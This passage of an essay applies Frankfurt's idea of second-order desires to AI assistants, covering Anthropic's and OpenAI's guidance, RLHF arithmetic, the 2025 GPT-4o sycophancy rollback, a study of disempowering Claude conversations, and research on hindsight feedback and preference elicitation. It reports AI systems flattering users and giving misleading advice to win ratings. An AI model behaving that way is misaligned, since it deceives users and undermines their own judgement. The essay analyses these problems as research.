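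Endorsement is also only one of several things that Anthropic wants Claude to consider. The others include the person's immediate desires, their "final goals", their right to make their own decisions, and their long-term flourishing. Final goals are the purposes behind a request, which are different from second-order volitions. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work. Likewise, Maya may ask for something funny because she wants to stop thinking about her job. That explains her request, but it doesn't show whether she wants that desire to determine how she spends the night.

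Because flourishing is on the list, Claude may have to weigh Maya's endorsement against her health. If she were wholly content with four hours' sleep, Frankfurt's test would favour letting her stay up, but concern for her wellbeing would favour at least mentioning the risk. Anthropic offers no formula for such cases. It wants Claude to care about people's long-term interests without being paternalistic, to avoid assuming too much about what they "really" want, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It also suggests relying on what people have long thought about being good company, such as that flattery and manipulation are corrosive and that moralising is disrespectful, and these standards apply whatever a person endorses.

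On engagement, Anthropic compares Claude to a trusted friend: "We don't return to such friends because we feel a compulsion to". The comparison concerns people's motives for returning, which can't be determined by counting their visits. It doesn't quite match Frankfurt's distinction, because his willing addict returns to the drug under compulsion and is delighted to do so.

Maya may also use Claude inside the video app rather than on Anthropic's own site. Anthropic calls a company that builds a product on Claude an "operator". It says that Claude should generally follow an operator's instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, but give them less benefit of the doubt the more harmful they could be. An instruction to talk only about videos would easily meet this standard. An instruction never to mention the user's own time limit is harder to judge, because it could plausibly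 harm the user even if it has a plausible reason, such as the app having a separate settings page. Anthropic says that operators can't override some of the things users are entitled to, but the standard of what a user "would endorse on reflection" doesn't by itself settle whether Maya's bedtime reminder is one of them.

### OpenAI's wording, and the lava cake

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

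In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the passage most relevant to passing impulses. OpenAI warns that a model that optimises for immediate approval is least useful in the cases people didn't foresee, and that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more deliberately. For example, it can point out that a user about to send an angry email might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

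OpenAI treats what a person would want on reflection as a reason for ChatGPT to speak up, but leaves the choice to the person. Likewise, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may assume that they still want the predictable hours they mentioned earlier, provided it states the assumption and lets them correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that when ChatGPT acts for a user within an agreed budget, it must not exceed the limit, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

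OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company wants models to follow a chain of command, running from OpenAI through developers to users, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Under this approach, instructions govern what the model does, and an instruction is not the same as an endorsed desire.

One example in the new Spec closely resembles Maya's case. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic, the model should ask one simple question and place the order if the user confirms that they want to make an exception. If the user instead asks for cupcakes for their child's class, the model shouldn't ask anything, because the earlier request didn't cover sweets for other people. If the user says from the start that they want the cake despite the earlier request,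 thezvi explains, the model should simply order it.

The standing request is about as clear an expression of a second-order volition as an assistant will get. By asking a single question before placing the order, the assistant can tell a user who forgot the rule from one who has decided to break it. But the question gives little protection against the craving itself, since a user who has one can type "yes" as easily as Maya can tap her override button.

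OpenAI's reason is that a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. When someone's desires change during an evening, that rule always favours the later desire. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, with an earlier rule that is at least considerably annoying to undo. That seems right for someone who has asked for it while calm, as long as they can also cancel it while calm. For everyone else, asking one question before complying is still a sensible default, because it would be hard to defend an assistant that refused to order a cake for an adult who had asked for it twice.

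thezvi's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations support at once, so they teach little about hard cases. The cake and the cupcakes do have this weakness. A harder case would be a user who says at midnight, "Order it, and stop asking me about this from now on." Half of that sentence makes an exception and the other half repeals the rule. An assistant could order the cake and leave the repeal until morning, but the Spec's rule about later instructions appears to favour carrying out both halves.

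### Training on immediate approval

Published rules describe what a company is aiming for. OpenAI said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, and Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude. Part of the difficulty lies in how developers train assistants. A common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, works roughly like this:

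1. The assistant produces two answers to the same request.
2. A person picks the answer they prefer.
3. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer.
4. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the usual assumption is that

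$$
\Pr(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}
$$

and, when the training has fully done its work,

$$
\frac{\text{new odds of A over B}}{\text{old odds of A over B}} = e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}
$$

where *β* is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose Maya asks at 11:40 whether another hour would really matter. Answer A says that she has had a long day and deserves it. Answer B says that she has a meeting at eight and had wanted to be asleep by now, but that it's up to her. If 65% of people prefer A, the odds in its favour are 1.86 to 1. With *β* = 0.2, training raises those odds to the fifth power, to about 22 to 1. An assistant that used to give each answer half the time would now tell Maya that she deserves it about 96% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the exaggeration is a general feature of a small *β*.)

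The method records which answer people prefer, but not whether they want that preference to count. Like the app's formula for ranking videos, it treats preferences people welcome the same as those they would rather not have. Approval doesn't always favour impulses, since many people like a blunt answer when they have asked for one. The risk of favouring impulses is greatest when the pleasant answer differs from the useful one and the person rates them immediately.

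In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, cites this as an example of the gap between those rules and models' behaviour. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

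The episode shows that a signal of immediate approval can push a widely used assistant in a direction its developer rejects, but it doesn't show what the users endorsed. Some who pressed thumbs-up may have wanted encouragement and been happy to want it. OpenAI couldn't tell them apart from users who enjoyed the praise but would rather have heard the truth, because both groups gave the same thumbs-up.

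OpenAI's revised Spec would help a little. Infobae reports that a user's feedback now counts as evidence of how they like answers to be written, but the model shouldn't infer that someone wants a slanted answer merely because they would probably enjoy one. A self-described committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they ask for a partisan view.

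### Approval and disempowerment in real conversations

A large study of Claude suggests that the GPT-4o update was not a freak case. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated, privacy-preserving methods to analyse 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would lead the user to:

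- form a distorted picture of reality,
- make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or
- act in ways that don't fit their values.

The risk to value judgements is a risk to the attitudes that Frankfurt's test relies on. For example, a user might ask whether their partner is a bad person and adopt the assistant's verdict. The risk to action is closer to the unwilling addict's problem, except that the push comes from an assistant instead of a craving. One worrying pattern the researchers describe is Claude writing whole personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

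Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a service that handled ten million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 of them daily. The rate was considerably higher when people talked about relationships and other personal matters. The researchers also found that disempowerment potential had become more common over time.

Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so a developer that trained on those ratings would reward some of the conversations it most wanted to avoid. But users gave below-average ratings to conversations where the text suggested that they had gone on to adopt a judgement or take an action that wasn't really theirs, and some of them expressed regret. The ratings stayed high where users had come to believe something false, as one would expect of Bob the believer.

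The study has limits. It measured potential for harm rather than actual harm, and a transcript seldom shows what somebody did after closing the app. An automated classifier decided which value judgements looked inauthentic, but if Ahlin is right, even a doctor who knows the patient can't reliably judge that. Only some users rate their conversations. The researchers studied one company's assistant, partly from inside that company, and they can't explain why the rate rose. Different users, more personal topics and changes in the model might all have contributed. The ratings result is more reliable because it depends less on the exact rate than on the difference between two groups of conversations.

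### Judging an answer after its consequences

To keep people from judging answers too early, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes having them judge later. It argues that someone rating an answer has to predict how things will turn out, and that the answer itself can distort the prediction. For example, a shop's assistant that confidently says a television has some feature gets a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet plugged the television in to check.

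Waiting for real consequences would be slow, so the researchers simulate them. After a conversation, the evaluator sees a plausible account of what happened next, such as the customer buying the television and finding the feature missing, before giving a rating. The researchers argue mathematically that this weakens the incentive to mislead, even when the assistant's own model of the world generates the simulated outcome, because the rating no longer depends on the evaluator's prediction of what will happen, which the assistant's answer could influence.

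Tests of hindsight feedback covered advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses, and used two standard training techniques. Assistants trained on ordinary feedback learned to give advice that satisfied users but served them badly. Those trained on hindsight feedback did substantially better, including when people evaluated the results. However, these tasks had checkable answers, such as whether a television has a particular feature.

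For Maya, hindsight would change which answer the assistant usually gives. Suppose that after reading how the next morning went, only 40% of evaluators still prefer the answer that says she deserves another hour. With the same *β*, the assistant would give that answer about 12% of the time instead of 96%. This result depends on the simulated morning. If it opens with her alarm clock, evaluators will side with sleep, but if it opens with her telling her sister about the swordsmith film, they may not. Hindsight also supplies facts about what happened but leaves open which desire she wanted to act on. It is therefore better at correcting a mistake like Lonnie's, who wants milk without knowing what it will do, than at correcting a conflict in the will.

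### Preferences that people haven't formed yet

Ratings and hindsight depend on the person having something to judge an answer by. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often don't. Someone buying their first hiking boots can state a size, a colour and a budget, but if they have never heard of lugs, they can't say how deep the lugs on the sole should be, and asking them more questions won't help.

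Saracay and colleagues borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of feature, and match each to something an assistant can do:

| Kind of feature | What the person needs | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Search (price, size) | Nothing, since they already know | Ask |
| Experience (how a neckline looks) | To see real options | Show examples |
| Credence (one fabric or another) | Knowledge of the subject | Explain |

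In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. In each of ten rounds, they could answer a question about one feature or ask for examples or an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once, and some asked for help with features that others had immediate answers about. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The sample was small, and nobody had to buy or wear the sweater. People who have just received an explanation may also feel they ought to have an opinion.

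The researchers then built a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books, based on real people's histories. Each shopper's target is the last item the real person bought or rated highly. Shoppers start aware of only a few of their preferences and become aware of others when the assistant asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns of conversation, the assistant searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one using the preferences they are aware of by then. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target.

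| Model | Preferences developed, on average | Clothes: right pick | Films: right pick | Books: right pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 1% |

Developing the shopper's preferences was a bigger problem than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it got the full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to develop them in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with more realistic shoppers. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and it used a fifth of its questions to ask shoppers to confirm things they had already said. No model routinely offered explanations. The two models given access to the shopper's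 past ratings barely improved.

When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, the share of preferences that shoppers developed rose from 44% to 61%, and the share of correct picks rose from 36% to 46%. So the model had been leaving out information shoppers needed, and a developer could fix that without a more capable model.

A language model played the shoppers and interpreted what the assistants said. It identified the feature a question was about only 74% of the time, so some of the low scores may be due to the benchmark rather than the assistants. The simulated shoppers are easier to help than real ones in one respect, because they need only one example or explanation and never forget or change their minds.

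The word "construct" also slightly overstates what the assistant does in the benchmark. Each shopper's target exists before the conversation begins, and the assistant only helps the shopper become aware of what they would like about it. An assistant that talked a shopper into wanting something else would fail. Outside the benchmark there is no target to check against, and an explanation that helps someone form a preference can also steer them towards a particular one. This raises again the worry about a system that influences the attitudes it then serves.

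The three kinds of feature apply quite well to Maya's evenings. She can say when she has to get up. She may need to try a week of long films and a week of short clips to learn which leaves her happier, and she may need somebody to explain how a late night affects the following afternoon. Frankfurt's test applies only to desires a person already has, so Maya can't use it until some of this has happened. Even then, learning what she likes is different from deciding which desires should move her to act. An assistant could help her discover that she prefers films to clips and leave her just as torn between films and sleep.

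### Whether preferences are the right target

Some researchers think it is a mistake to make preferences of any kind the target of alignment. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences don't adequately represent human values, and that people are not best understood as trying to satisfy their preferences. They would instead align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them.

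In an example from the new Model Spec, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. In Clubic's account, the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The lie would be unacceptable even if this user endorsed it wholeheartedly, at every order of desire, and the natural explanation is that an honest assistant doesn't tell such lies for anybody.

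A defender of second-order volitions can grant all this. Frankfurt's test identifies which of the user's desires is the user's own, and it was never meant to license everything that would satisfy that desire. Standards for the assistant's role can rule out the lie to the airline, but they must also cover cases where a user's wants conflict and nobody else is affected. For those cases, "serve the desire she wants to act on" is a reasonable candidate. The defender might also worry about the negotiation, because the people with a stake in how assistants behave include employers, advertisers and worried relatives, and Maya may not want any of them to have a say over cleaver videos.

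*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. A ranking of preferences can contain anything, including impulse purchases, social pressure and addiction, and does not distinguish these from what a person values. The paper acknowledges that other researchers add meta-preferences to fix this, but argues that every such repair relies on an outside judgement, for instance about which conditions distort a choice, and can only exclude bad preferences without explaining why the rest are worth serving. A ranking also leaves out reasons. It can record that someone puts their health first, but not that they do so to be there for their children.

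"Full-Stack Alignment" criticizes documents like the Model Spec and Claude's constitution, which state values in ordinary prose and rely on the model to interpret them. It proposes "thick models of value", structured representations that would separate lasting values from fleeting preferences and keep track of the reasons behind them. In one example, an assistant asked about health works out that the user means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The paper acknowledges that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

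The objection that an account borrows its standard from outside the person is weaker against Frankfurt's account than against most other repairs. The unwilling addict himself rejects his craving, so nobody else needs a theory of the good life to classify it. The objection is stronger when a designer has to find out what Maya endorses, because deciding which of her statements to trust requires an outside judgement, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies. It also has force in cases like Beth's, where the second-order volition is clear but the way she came to have it is the problem.

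The defender can also turn the objection around by arguing that, in one respect, asking Maya protects her better from other people's opinions than asking what most people value. Edelman and colleagues want their models to pick out what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, and to filter out tastes, along with fads and addictions. Maya's fondness for restoration videos is a taste. If she is glad to have it and wants it to fill her Friday evenings, Frankfurt's test favours acting on it, but a model that picked out only recognised values might leave it out.

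Their point about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose an assistant has stored only that Maya wants her desire for sleep to prevail on weeknights. When she is on holiday by herself, it has no basis for deciding whether to mention the time. If it has also stored her reason, which is that she is short-tempered with everyone when she's tired, it can infer that the reason hardly applies while she is alone. A defender of second-order volitions can let the assistant store the reason with the volition, but once the assistant relies on the reason to decide what to do during her holiday, Watson will say that the volition's authority came from the reason all along.
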